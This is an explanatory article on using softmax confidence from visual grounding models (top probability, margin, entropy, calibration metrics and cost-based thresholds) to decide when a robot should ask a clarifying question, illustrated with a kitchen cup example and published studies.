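# Softmax Confidence in Vision-Language Grounding as a Signal for When to Ask for Help

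## What is a calibrated grounding model?

Visual grounding is the task of finding the object in an image or a 3D scene that a phrase refers to. A grounding model takes the scene and the phrase and picks out one object, or a region around it. Robots use such models to find the object a person has asked for aloud, and photo editors can use them to find the part of a picture a user means. The models make mistakes, especially when several similar objects are in view, so a confidence score for each choice can help a robot decide whether to go ahead or check with a person first. This score is usually a probability, which the model computes with the softmax function. A grounding model is calibrated when these probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated model gives its choices a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them are the object the speaker meant.

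### Four cups and one request

Someone in a kitchen asks a robot for "the cup by the sink". The robot's camera shows four cups: a white one beside the tap, a blue one on the draining board, one on the table and one on a shelf. These four are the candidate set, the objects the model chooses from. The cup the speaker has in mind is the referent, and the other three are distractors, candidates that resemble the referent.

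The model gives each candidate a raw score, called a logit. Suppose the logits are 2 for the white cup, 1.5 for the blue one, 0 for the cup on the table and −1 for the one on the shelf. Logits can be any size and have no unit, so the softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. For candidate k with logit zₖ,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The four exponentials, 7.39, 4.48, 1 and 0.37, add up to 13.24. Dividing each by that total gives about 0.56, 0.34, 0.08 and 0.03. Most systems use the top probability, 0.56, as the model's confidence, but they can also use its lead over the second-highest probability or the spread of probability over all four cups.

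Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a phrase that fits every cup badly can produce the same 0.56 as one that fits them all well. The probabilities also depend on which candidates are included. If the detector that proposes the candidates misses the blue cup, the white cup's probability rises to 0.84, even though the logits for the remaining three cups are the same.

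### Which grounding models give a distribution

The most convenient design for this purpose scores every region. In *Comprehension-guided referring expressions*, Luo and Shakhnarovich (2017) represented each region and the phrase as vectors and used their dot product as the logit. They trained the model both with the softmax, which makes the regions compete for a total probability of one, and with the logistic function, which gives a separate probability that the phrase fits each region. For the four cups, the logistic function gives 0.88, 0.82, 0.50 and 0.27. These are reasonable as separate probabilities, but they sum to 2.47, so they are not a distribution over the cups. Dividing them by their sum would give the white cup 0.36, whereas the softmax gave it 0.56.

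Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, estimate how likely a person describing a given region would be to produce the phrase, then use Bayes' rule to convert those likelihoods into a probability for each region. If every region is equally likely to be the topic before the phrase is known, this is a softmax with log-likelihoods as logits. They note that this assumption roughly suits their dataset but that a real application should allow for some objects being more salient than others. A softmax can also be applied to objects in a 3D scene. Zakrzewski, Shpir and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement versus Softmax under Spatial Disambiguation*, audited a model that gives one logit to each object in a scanned room and takes the largest softmax value as its confidence.

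CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a contrastive scorer. Its training pulled matching images and captions together in a shared vector space and pushed mismatched ones apart. To ground a phrase with it, a developer crops out each cup, measures the similarity between each crop and the phrase, multiplies the similarities by a scale factor and applies the softmax. This produces a probability distribution over the cups, but the scale factor strongly affects it. At a scale of 100, a similarity gap of only 0.01 becomes a gap of one logit, or odds of 2.7 to 1. CLIP also learned to match whole pictures to captions, which is a somewhat different task from telling similar cups apart.

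Detectors such as Grounding DINO and OWL-ViT take a phrase and return boxes, each with its own score. Developers mostly use the scores to filter boxes. *CRAG-MM-Diagnostics* (2026), a study of question answering about images, set the cut-off at 0.4 for Grounding DINO and 0.1 for OWL-ViT. So large a gap suggests that a score of 0.3 does not mean the same thing in both models. The scores of the remaining boxes need not sum to one. A developer can normalize them so that they do, but the resulting distribution then depends partly on the developer's choices.

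Large vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, often give a box without a confidence score. Many write the box as a sequence of coordinates in text, a format that *IoU-PD* (2026) calls generative grounding. The prompt in *CRAG-MM-Diagnostics* asked such models for only four pixel coordinates, which were to outline the full image if no particular region applied. Nothing in that output indicates how uncertain the model is. The model does assign a probability to each piece of text it writes, but here those probabilities are for digits. Two boxes with left edges at pixels 95 and 96 can frame the same cup, so the probability of that cup is spread across many different coordinate strings.

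Other models, such as Molmo, return the coordinates of a point in the image. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) needed a prediction for every region, so they used a separate detector to propose regions and matched each point to a region by its distance from the region's centre. For models that return boxes, they matched by overlap. A matched region gets a 1 and every other region a 0. These values don't show degrees of confidence, so they had to estimate confidence from outside the model, using its past performance on similar labelled examples.

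The last kind names a numbered region. Set-of-Mark prompting draws a number on each candidate in the image, and the model replies with a number. The probabilities the model gives to "1", "2", "3" and "4" as its next piece of text, rescaled to sum to one, again form a distribution over the four cups. This distribution may not be available, however. Zhang and colleagues treat current vision-language models as black boxes with no accessible confidence, and Zakrzewski and colleagues point out that 3D language models which name objects by identifier often sample one answer and discard the rest.

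### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(choice is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Calibration in this sense is a condition on groups of requests. A single answer of 0.56 can't be calibrated or miscalibrated, because the white cup either is the referent or it isn't, but we can check whether the model is right on about 56% of the requests where its top probability is near 0.56. The condition also covers only the top probability, so a model could satisfy it while its lower probabilities, such as the 0.34 for the blue cup, were badly off. This matters for a robot that needs to ask "the white one or the blue one?"

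No test contains enough requests with a confidence of exactly 0.56, so testers group requests into bins by confidence. Here is an invented test of 100 requests. Each request has four candidates, so the top probability is always at least 0.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, every request in a bin has the same confidence.

| Confidence bin | Requests | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
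| 0.25–0.50 | 20 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.50–0.75 | 30 | 0.65 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.75–1.00 | 50 | 0.90 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots these bins with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Here the model is underconfident in the first bin, which sits slightly above the diagonal, and overconfident in the other two, which fall below it. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many requests each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few requests.

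The expected calibration error (ECE) deals with that by weighting each gap by the bin's share of the requests:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of requests in bin m and N the total. For the table this is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.105. On average, then, confidence and accuracy differ by about ten percentage points.

ECE depends on how the requests are binned. If all 100 requests go into one bin, the mean confidence is 0.725 and the accuracy is 0.64. The ECE then drops to 0.085 because the underconfident requests cancel some of the overconfident ones. Zakrzewski and colleagues use ten bins and other work uses fifteen, so small differences between figures from different papers deserve little weight. Zhang and colleagues also report an adaptive version in which every bin holds the same number of requests. A model that is nearly always right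 can also get a low ECE by giving uniformly high confidence, even to its mistakes, a separate weakness that *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) mentions.

Two other measures need no bins. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence on request i, and yᵢ is 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong. Choosing the white cup at 0.56 costs 0.20 if that is the referent and 0.31 if it is not. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks instead at the probability the model gave to the true referent, whichever candidate that was:

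NLL = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(referent)

In the kitchen example, the penalty is 0.58 if the speaker meant the white cup, 1.08 for the blue one and 3.58 for the one on the shelf. The penalty has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average, whereas a single request can add at most 1 to the sum used to compute the Brier score. Lower scores are better on both measures. A model can also lower them by getting more requests right, so neither measures calibration alone.

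### Calibration is not ranking

A second model could make the same 64 right and 36 wrong choices as the one in the table but assign a confidence of 0.64 to every choice. All its requests would fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE would be zero, much better than the first model's. But its confidence would be useless for deciding when to ask, because it is the same for every request and so gives a robot no basis for querying one sooner than another.

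The second model gives every answer the same confidence, so it cannot rank right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure of this ranking is AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the share of bets you would win if you repeatedly drew one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one had the higher confidence, with ties counting half. The second model ties every time and scores 0.5, while the model in the table scores 0.68. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, and gives this as a reason to report both figures. The Brier score, where lower is better, penalizes both poor calibration and poor ranking. It is slightly better for the model in the table, at 0.217 against 0.230.

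Conversely, a model can be poorly calibrated but still separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that is right only 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.40, which is very poor, but its AUROC is a perfect 1, so anyone who acts only on answers with a confidence of 0.6 never makes a mistake.

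In real models, too, calibration can improve without confidence getting better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. When *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* fitted a mapping from raw confidence to correctness for one small language model answering trivia questions, ECE fell from 64 to 6 percentage points while AUROC stayed at 0.74. Any rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order does not change AUROC. Dividing logits by a fitted temperature can change that order when there are more than two candidates, and Galil and colleagues found that this usually improved the ranking in image classifiers. Accuracy does not guarantee good ranking either. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) compared ten malware detectors, and the one that detected best was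 never the one whose confidence ranked its errors best.

For a robot that asks about its least confident choices, it matters most that the confidence scores rank those choices well. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, defend the softmax on the grounds that its values may still put the answers in a sensible order even if they are poor probabilities. Calibration becomes necessary when somebody uses the number itself, for instance to weigh a 20% chance of fetching the wrong cup against the nuisance of a question.

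### Coverage and the risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of requests on which the system acts without asking. A system defers when it declines to act on the model's choice, and the simplest way to decide when to defer is to set a threshold on confidence. If the robot in the table acts only at 0.75 or above, its coverage is 0.5 and it gets 10 of the 50 requests it acts on wrong, an error rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises coverage to 0.8 and the error rate to 31%. With no threshold, the robot acts on every request and gets 36% wrong. Plotting the error rate against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. This curve isn't useful for the flat model, because any threshold lets through all its requests or none, and acting on a random half would still give an error rate of about 36%.

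Zakrzewski and colleagues tested a grounding model on 7,749 requests in scanned rooms that contained at least two objects of the kind described. The model chose the wrong object 62% of the time when it acted on every request. When it acted only if its top probability was at least about 0.82, the error rate fell to 29%, at 18% coverage. They then kept the same choices but replaced softmax confidence with the share of earlier training checkpoints that agreed with the final choice. At the same coverage, the error rate was 35%. Because the choices were identical, the six-point difference comes entirely from worse ranking by the checkpoint score. Even with softmax confidence, the robot would ask for help with about four in five requests and get almost three in ten of the others wrong.

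Comparing curves can also reverse a judgement based on accuracy. Among the image classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM. But no threshold could raise EfficientNet-V2-XL above 95% accuracy, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at any coverage below one half. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) cautions that deferring more requests usually, but not always, lowers the error rate on the rest. If the most confident answers include many of the mistakes, a stricter threshold raises the error rate.

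### Refusing, handing over and asking

A risk-coverage curve drops a request once the system declines to act on it, but a kitchen robot must still respond to the speaker. It can refuse, which leaves the speaker without a cup. Geifman and El-Yaniv formalise this case with a classifier that returns either its answer or "don't know". The robot can also hand the task to a person. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that alerts the driver to take the wheel, and Guo and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that passes uncertain cases to doctors. The result then depends on how good the person is at the task and whether they are paying attention.

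The robot can instead ask a question, keep the task and use the answer as new evidence. Suppose it asks whether the speaker means the white cup. If the answer is yes, the robot knows which cup to pick. If the answer is no, it rules out the white cup and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, which gives 0.77 for the blue cup, 0.17 for the one on the table and 0.06 for the one on the shelf. The robot in Zhang and colleagues' experiments can confirm a single object in this way or ask an open question such as "which cup do you mean?", whose answer may provide evidence about every candidate at once. To choose either kind of question and use the reply, the robot needs believable probabilities for the other cups as well as for its top choice.

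## How do top probability, margin and entropy trigger a question?

Most systems that ask questions reduce the softmax distribution to a single number and compare it with a cut-off. Three such numbers are in common use. With p₍₁₎ for the largest probability among K candidates and p₍₂₎ for the second largest, they are:

top probability = p₍₁₎

top-two margin = p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎

entropy = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The robot asks when the top probability or the margin falls below its cut-off, or when the entropy rises above its own cut-off. Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K candidates are equally likely. For the four cups in the kitchen, the top probability is 0.56, the margin is 0.22 and the entropy is 0.99 nats, out of a maximum of 1.39.

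### Two requests with the same top probability

Suppose the robot receives two more requests, A and B, each with four candidates.

| Request | Probabilities | Top probability | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.24 |

In request A, two cups fit the phrase almost equally well. In request B, one cup fits best and the other three share the remaining probability. A cut-off on top probability treats the two requests alike. With a margin cut-off of 0.2, the robot asks about A and acts on B. With an entropy cut-off of 1 nat, it acts on A and asks about B.

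The measures disagree because each leaves out different information. Top probability doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided, which is the reason *Active Learning in Physics* (2023), a review of methods for choosing which examples a person should label, gives for also using the second-highest probability. But the margin between the two doesn't show how high they are, or how probability is divided among the other candidates. The margin is 0.10 for two candidates at 0.55 and 0.45, and also for ten candidates with one at 0.19 and nine at 0.09, where the model's choice is probably wrong.

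Entropy uses every probability, but very different distributions can have the same entropy. If one cup has 0.77 and the other three have about 0.08 each, the entropy is 0.79 nats, the same as for A. A robot with an entropy cut-off would have to treat a 77% favourite the same way as a near coin-flip between two cups.

If the probabilities are accurate, A and B each carry a 50% chance of fetching the wrong cup, so the robot has the same reason to ask about both. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* cites a general result that no other confidence score beats top probability when the softmax gives the true probabilities and all mistakes count equally. Margin or entropy can do better only when the softmax is systematically wrong or some mistakes matter more than others.

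The other two numbers are more useful for choosing the question. In A, the robot can ask whether the speaker means the first cup, and a "no" leaves the second with a probability of 0.96. In B, a "no" leaves three cups at 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, so an open question would be better.

### Two candidates

The three signals can rank requests differently only when there are at least three candidates. With two candidates and a top probability of p, the margin is 2p − 1 and the entropy depends only on p. As p rises from 0.5 to 1, the margin grows and the entropy shrinks, so all three signals give the same ranking. For this reason, *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) implements only top probability to choose training examples in a two-class problem.

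When two objects share all the probability, a cut-off on any one of these signals converts exactly into a cut-off on the others. For example, asking when the top probability is below 0.75 is the same as asking when the margin is below 0.5 or when the entropy is above 0.56 nats. A test in which most scenes contain two plausible objects therefore provides little evidence about which signal is best.

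### The number of candidates

Suppose the leading candidate is 2 logits ahead of every rival. Its probability is 0.88 with one rival, 0.71 with three and 0.45 with nine. Its lead over each rival stays the same, but every added rival increases the softmax denominator. The leader would have to be 4.2 logits ahead to reach 0.88 against nine rivals. The margin also falls, from 0.76 with one rival to 0.39 with nine, while the entropy rises from 0.37 to 1.89 nats. The robot will therefore ask more often in a crowded scene if the cut-off is fixed.

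Some of that extra asking is justified, because more candidates mean more ways to be wrong. Zakrzewski and colleagues found that their model's mean top probability fell from 0.77, when the room held one object of the kind described, to 0.43 when it held four or more. Accuracy fell even further, from 0.84 to 0.33. A lower top probability is harder to justify when the detector creates the extra candidates. If it draws two boxes around the same cup, they split the cup's probability, and the result can look exactly like A even though there is nothing to ask about.

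Dividing the entropy by ln K gives a number between 0 and 1 for any number of candidates. The result is 0.57 for A and 0.90 for B. This doesn't change how scenes of the same size rank, since every entropy is divided by the same number, but it can overcorrect across scenes of different sizes. Two equally probable cups score 1 when they are the only candidates. If the detector adds eighteen objects that receive almost no probability, the score drops to 0.23, though the request is just as unclear.

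One way around this is to remove the unlikely candidates first. *MIGU* (2026), a planning method for robot arms, keeps the smallest set of top candidates that holds at least 90% of the probability, then rescales their probabilities to sum to one. For A, this leaves two cups at 0.51 and 0.49, and dividing their entropy by ln 2 gives almost exactly 1. B keeps all four cups and stays at 0.90. Removing the unlikely candidates therefore reverses the order under normalized entropy, making A the more uncertain request.

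### Temperature can reorder requests

Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number T, never changes which candidate comes first within a request. It can still change which of two requests has the higher confidence, as *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) points out. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) explains how, with a formula for the top probability after scaling:

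p₍₁₎ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ / T))

where dⱼ is the number of logits by which rival j trails the leader. With a single rival the sum has one term, so a request with a larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature.

When requests have more than one rival, changing the temperature can change which request has the lowest top probability. For example, suppose one request has a single rival 1 logit behind the top candidate, and another has three rivals, each 1.8 logits behind. At T = 1 their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.67, so a robot that can ask only one question would ask about the second request. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.92, so it would ask about the first. The order flips at a temperature of about 0.73.

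Lowering the temperature shrinks the terms for distant rivals fastest, so the nearest rival matters more. Raising it gives the distant rivals more weight. The top probabilities of A and B are therefore equal at T = 1 but differ at other temperatures. At T = 0.5 they are 0.52 for A and 0.75 for B, while at T = 2 they are 0.44 for A and 0.37 for B. The order of the entropies can also reverse. A has the lower entropy in the table, but at T = 0.25 its entropy is 0.69 nats and B's is 0.19.

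*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* nevertheless concludes that swaps are rare, since two requests have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This does not follow, because two requests swap whenever their crossing point lies between the old and new temperatures. In the example above, every temperature below 0.73 gives the new order. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved the ranking in image classifiers, which also suggests that swaps are common enough to matter, at least with many classes. Scenes with two or three serious candidates offer fewer opportunities for swaps.

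A developer who wants a ranking that temperature cannot affect can use the gap between the top two logits instead of the gap between the top two probabilities. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* notes that temperature scaling preserves this ranking because it divides every gap by the same T. The developer still has to adjust the cut-off when T changes, whether it applies to the logit gap or to top probability. With a top-probability cut-off of 0.75, the robot would have asked about both example requests before scaling to T = 0.5 and about neither afterwards.

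### A margin between raw scores

The robot arm in *Interactively Picking Real-World Objects with Unconstrained Spoken Language Instructions* (Hatori, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2017) used a margin without a softmax. It moved household objects between four boxes in response to speech. Its model compared the instruction with a cropped image of each object and scored the match by cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. If the best object's score beat all the others by more than a set margin, the arm moved that object. Otherwise, the system highlighted every object within the margin on a screen and asked the operator to explain further. It then added each object's scores for the original instruction and the explanation, and chose again.

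Because the scores are not normalized to sum to one, objects that fit the phrase badly do not shrink the gap between the top two. However, having more objects raises the chance that one of them scores within the margin of the top object, and the scenes held about twenty objects on average.

Hatori and colleagues found the margin hard to tune. The robot keeps asking if the margin is too wide and guesses if it is too narrow. They proposed linking it to the margin used in training, where each correct pairing of sentence and object was meant to score at least 0.1 above any mismatched pairing.

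The rule flagged 21% of 898 written test instructions as ambiguous. The model's top choice was right for 94.9% of the unflagged instructions and 63.6% of the flagged ones. These figures imply that the rule caught about two-thirds of the errors, but most of its questions were about objects the model had already chosen correctly.

Clarification raised overall accuracy from 88.0% to 92.7%, though no person answered questions in this test. The "reply" was another annotator's description of the same object, the one that shared the fewest words with the first. A second description might help with any instruction, flagged or not, and Hatori and colleagues don't report the accuracy from adding one to a random 21% of instructions. They also tuned the model's settings on the same validation data, so the accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

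In trials with the real arm, seven people gave instructions for 97 picks, and the robot asked 44 questions about the object or the destination box. It selected the right object 75.3% of the time, compared with 88.0% in simulation, even though it could now ask questions. Hatori and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to differences in camera position, lighting and colour temperature. In the 34 trials that included objects missing from the training data, the robot asked more questions per pick than in the other trials (0.53 against 0.41) but chose the right object less often (70.6% against 77.8%).

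### A cut-off of 0.65 on top probability

*A Model-Agnostic Approach for Semantically Driven Disambiguation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Dogan, Patel et al., 2024) describes a system for finding objects that are out of sight. When asked for a wine glass, the system first predicts which of seven rooms it is in, then which of eight kinds of place, such as a shelf or a sink. This is not grounding in the strict sense, because the probabilities are over rooms and places. But the system uses the plain top-probability rule, asking a question when the highest probability is 0.65 or below.

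Dogan and colleagues based the rule on how confident one of their models was on test data. For rooms, its mean top probability was 0.90 when it was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. For places, the means were closer, at 0.79 and 0.56, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.12. A cut-off of 0.65 falls between the means in both cases, but for places the two groups overlap. If the values were roughly normally distributed, about one in six right answers would trigger a question and more than one in five wrong answers would not. They chose 0.65 by experiment, not by weighing the harm of a mistake against the inconvenience of a question. For the large language models they also tested, which were overconfident, they used 0.99.

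Once the top probability has triggered a question, the system uses entropy to choose what to ask. It works out how much each possible answer would reduce the entropy and asks about the property with the largest average reduction. For instance, it might ask whether the glass is full or empty. The system makes the simplifying assumption that all possible answers are equally likely.

Dogan and colleagues tested the model on 713 object descriptions written by crowd workers, after discarding every description that mentioned the object's room or place. The answers came from labels that annotators had given the objects beforehand. The model's first guess at the room was right 22% of the time without questions, 58% with randomly chosen questions and 72% with entropy-based ones.

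This is good evidence for using entropy to choose a question, but it is a weak test of the 0.65 cut-off. The system could ask at most two questions per object and asked 1.80 on average, so at least four objects in five received both. A system that always asked twice would have behaved almost identically. The cut-off came from data on which the model identified the room correctly in 95% of cases, and these descriptions were far harder.

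### Entropy over answers

Vision-language models that do not score every object can still give probabilities for a few fixed answers. *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities in a method called AIUTA. A simulated robot searches a home for, for example, a particular picture among about five others, knowing only the word "picture". When it sees a picture, a vision-language model describes it, and a language model writes questions to check the description, such as whether the wall is light blue. The vision-language model must reply "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". AIUTA divides the entropy over those three replies by ln 3, treats the answer as uncertain if the result is above 0.75, and removes uncertain details from the description.

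Because AIUTA divides entropy by ln 3, an even split between "Yes" and "No", with nothing on "I don't know", scores 0.63 and counts as certain. The model has to put about 4% on "I don't know" before such a split crosses the cut-off. In practice, AIUTA probably catches many near-even splits, but only because the model gives "I don't know" some probability.

In AIUTA, a score from the language model, not entropy, determines when the robot asks the person a question. The model scores how well the cleaned-up description matches the information the robot has about the target. At 7 or above, the robot concludes that it has found the picture and stops. Below 5 it moves on, and between the two it asks. When Taioli and colleagues removed the lower limit, the robot asked 4.6 questions per successful search instead of 1.68, and its success rate fell from 14.5% to 9.9%. Removing the self-questioning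 stage, which includes the entropy check, lowered the success rate to 8.6%.

Taioli and colleagues also tested the entropy check alone on 502 questions about images, using a score that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones but not abstentions. Entropy scored 21.1, an energy score computed from the logits 20.5, and a method based on the most probable answer 15.9. Because they describe this last method as simply selecting the most probable answer, the comparison doesn't show that entropy is better than a cut-off on top probability.

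*StreamClarify* (Shao, Chen and Nahrstedt, 2026) uses entropy as the direct trigger in an assistant that answers questions about live video. Before answering, the model predicts "Yes" or "No" for whether its answer would rely on the video so far rather than on general knowledge. High entropy over those two words triggers a request for clarification. With only two options, top probability or margin would select the same queries.

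Shao and colleagues set each model's cut-off so that it flagged about 30% of queries, which fixes how often the assistant interrupts the user but not how many errors it misses. They chose the cut-offs on the same queries they used for evaluation. At similar rates of asking, the model's initial error rate was more than 18 percentage points higher on flagged queries than on randomly selected ones. A weakness of the signal is that entropy is also low when the model confidently answers "No", meaning that its answer would not come from the video, so the assistant goes ahead without asking.

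### Attention maps

Abrini and Chetouani (2026), in *CLUE*, use the model's attention weights instead of its output probabilities to trigger a question. They wanted a separate trigger because a model trained only on conversations that contain a clarifying question learns to ask every time, even when the instruction is clear. Attention weights measure how strongly the model links the words of an instruction to each part of the image. In a picture with two apples, the weights form two peaks for "detect the apple" but only one for "detect the red apple".

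CLUE averages the weights for the instruction into a 32-by-32 map and passes it to a small neural network, which estimates the probability that the instruction is ambiguous. The weights come from the model's layer 14, which gave the best results of the layers Abrini and Chetouani compared. They trained the network on data from about 4,000 pairs of images and instructions, many showing simulated tabletop scenes. The labels recorded whether the instruction singled out one object, so the network learned to recognize ambiguity rather than predict the model's mistakes.

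They measured the detector by F1, which combines the share of flagged instructions that are ambiguous with the share of ambiguous instructions that get flagged. It scored 0.846 on held-out examples of the same kind and 0.765 on real photographs from another dataset. Half the instructions for those photographs were ambiguous, so flagging every instruction would score 0.667. The detector flagged 87% of the ambiguous ones, but about a third of the instructions it flagged were clear.

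Abrini and Chetouani got better results with a simpler design, in which they fine-tuned the first half of the model's layers to write "yes" or "no" to whether the instruction was ambiguous. F1 rose to 0.907 on the first test and 0.836 on the photographs. Neither test included a cut-off on candidate probabilities, so it is unclear whether attention maps or written answers improve on the three softmax signals. Abrini and Chetouani favour the maps because they also show where the confusion is, which could let a robot point to the two apples when it asks. In the model fine-tuned to write answers, the attention maps were noisy and no longer picked out the competing objects.

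## Where should the threshold for asking be set?

The best threshold depends on how much a wrong pick costs compared with a question. Suppose a right pick is worth R to the speaker, a wrong pick costs L, and a question costs c in time and annoyance. Suppose also that the question is fully informative, so that the robot knows the referent for certain once the speaker has answered. Asking is then worth R − c. Acting straight away is worth pR − (1 − p)L on average, where p is the top probability and is accurate. The robot should ask when

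R − c > pR − (1 − p)L

which rearranges to

p < 1 − c / (R + L)

If a wrong pick carries no penalty beyond the lost reward (L = 0) and asking subtracts a fifth of the reward (c = 0.2R), the threshold is 0.8. If a wrong pick also does harm equal to four times the reward (L = 4R), the threshold rises to 0.96. A larger penalty for asking lowers the threshold. With L = 0 and c above 0.75R, it falls below 0.25, and the robot never asks because the top probability among four cups is always at least 0.25.

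This is a version of a rule that Chow (1957) worked out for machines that read printed characters. Chow treated recognition as a problem in decision theory, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Researchers call a machine's ability to decline to answer a reject option. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the field to papers that Chow and Martin Hellman published in 1970.

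The formula also shows what a hand-picked threshold implies about the burden of asking. If the probabilities are accurate, Dogan and colleagues' threshold of 0.65 makes sense when asking a question is 35% as bad as making a wrong pick instead of a right one. Their threshold of 0.99 for large language models would imply 1%, but it is that high only to compensate for the models' overconfidence.

The robot may still pick wrongly after asking, because the speaker may mishear the question or the robot may misunderstand the reply. If the robot picks correctly with probability a after asking, the threshold becomes a − c/(R + L). With a = 0.9, the threshold in the first example drops from 0.8 to 0.7.

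### When the probabilities are wrong

Suppose a model gives its choice a probability of 0.85 but is right on only 60% of such requests. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot acts and earns 0.6R on average, when asking would have earned 0.8R. The opposite mistake loses less reward. If the model gives its choice a probability of 0.7 but is right 95% of the time, the robot asks and earns 0.8R, when acting would have earned 0.95R on average.

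Underconfidence lowers the payoff by at most c per request, because at worst the model asks a needless question, while overconfidence can lower it by up to R + L − c, which is far more when wrong picks are harmful. A developer who is unsure about a model's calibration therefore has a reason to set the threshold somewhat too high.

However, not every calibration error matters. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot acts at either 0.88 or 0.96. A model that gives 0.96 when it is right 88% of the time adds to the ECE but does no harm here, while a smaller error that crosses the threshold changes whether the robot acts or asks.

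*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. For grounding, it might be better to set thresholds by the number of similar objects. Zakrzewski and colleagues' model was underconfident in rooms with one object of the kind described and overconfident in rooms with four or more. With a single threshold, it would probably ask too many questions in the first kind of room and too few in the second.

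### The value of a yes/no question

A robot that can ask only yes/no questions often can't identify the referent with one of them. It then needs to estimate how much a particular question would help. *MIGU* does this for spoken instructions that come with a pointing gesture, in the following steps:

1. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, draws a box around each candidate and gives it a confidence between 0 and 1. The system multiplies this by a score for how well the candidate fits the pointing direction, then rescales the results to sum to one.
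2. It drops the unlikely candidates, using the 90% cut from the previous section.
3. It values acting now at the top probability times the reward for success.
4. The vision-language model checks each candidate against a fixed list of attributes, such as colour, size, shape and relative position. Any attribute that some candidates have and others lack can become a question, unless the speaker has already mentioned it.
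5. For each question, the system works out the probability of a "yes" and of a "no", how the candidates' probabilities would change after each answer, and the value of acting then. The average of those two values, minus the cost of asking, is the value of the question.
6. The robot asks the best question if it is worth more than acting now. Once it has the answer, it acts without asking anything else.

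The fifth step has a simple form. A question divides the candidates into a "yes" group and a "no" group, and after the answer the robot picks the most likely candidate in the group that remains. It therefore ends up with the right object if the referent is the leader of either group. This gives

value of question = R × (highest probability in "yes" group + highest probability in "no" group) − c

The table below shows the result for requests A (0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01) and B (0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16) from the previous section, with L = 0 and c = 0.2R. For comparison, the last column shows the result for a fully informative question.

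| Request | Act now | Best yes/no question | Fully informative question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51R | 0.80R | 0.80R |
| B | 0.50R | 0.47R | 0.80R |

In A, only two cups remain after the second step, and one question is enough to identify the one the speaker means, so the robot asks. In B, all four cups remain. The best question would raise the chance of a right pick from 0.50 to 0.67, which is too little to justify asking, so the robot acts and fetches the wrong cup half the time.

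The most useful yes/no question is always one that separates the top two candidates, and what it adds is the second-highest probability. If such a question is available, the whole procedure reduces to asking when

p₍₂₎ > c / (R + L)

where p₍₂₎ is measured after the unlikely candidates have gone. *MIGU* itself has no L. A fully informative question adds all the probability outside the top candidate, which is why Chow's rule looks at p₍₁₎. The threshold therefore depends on the kind of question the robot can ask. A robot that could ask "which cup do you mean?" would do better to ask about B as well, provided the question cost less than 0.5R.

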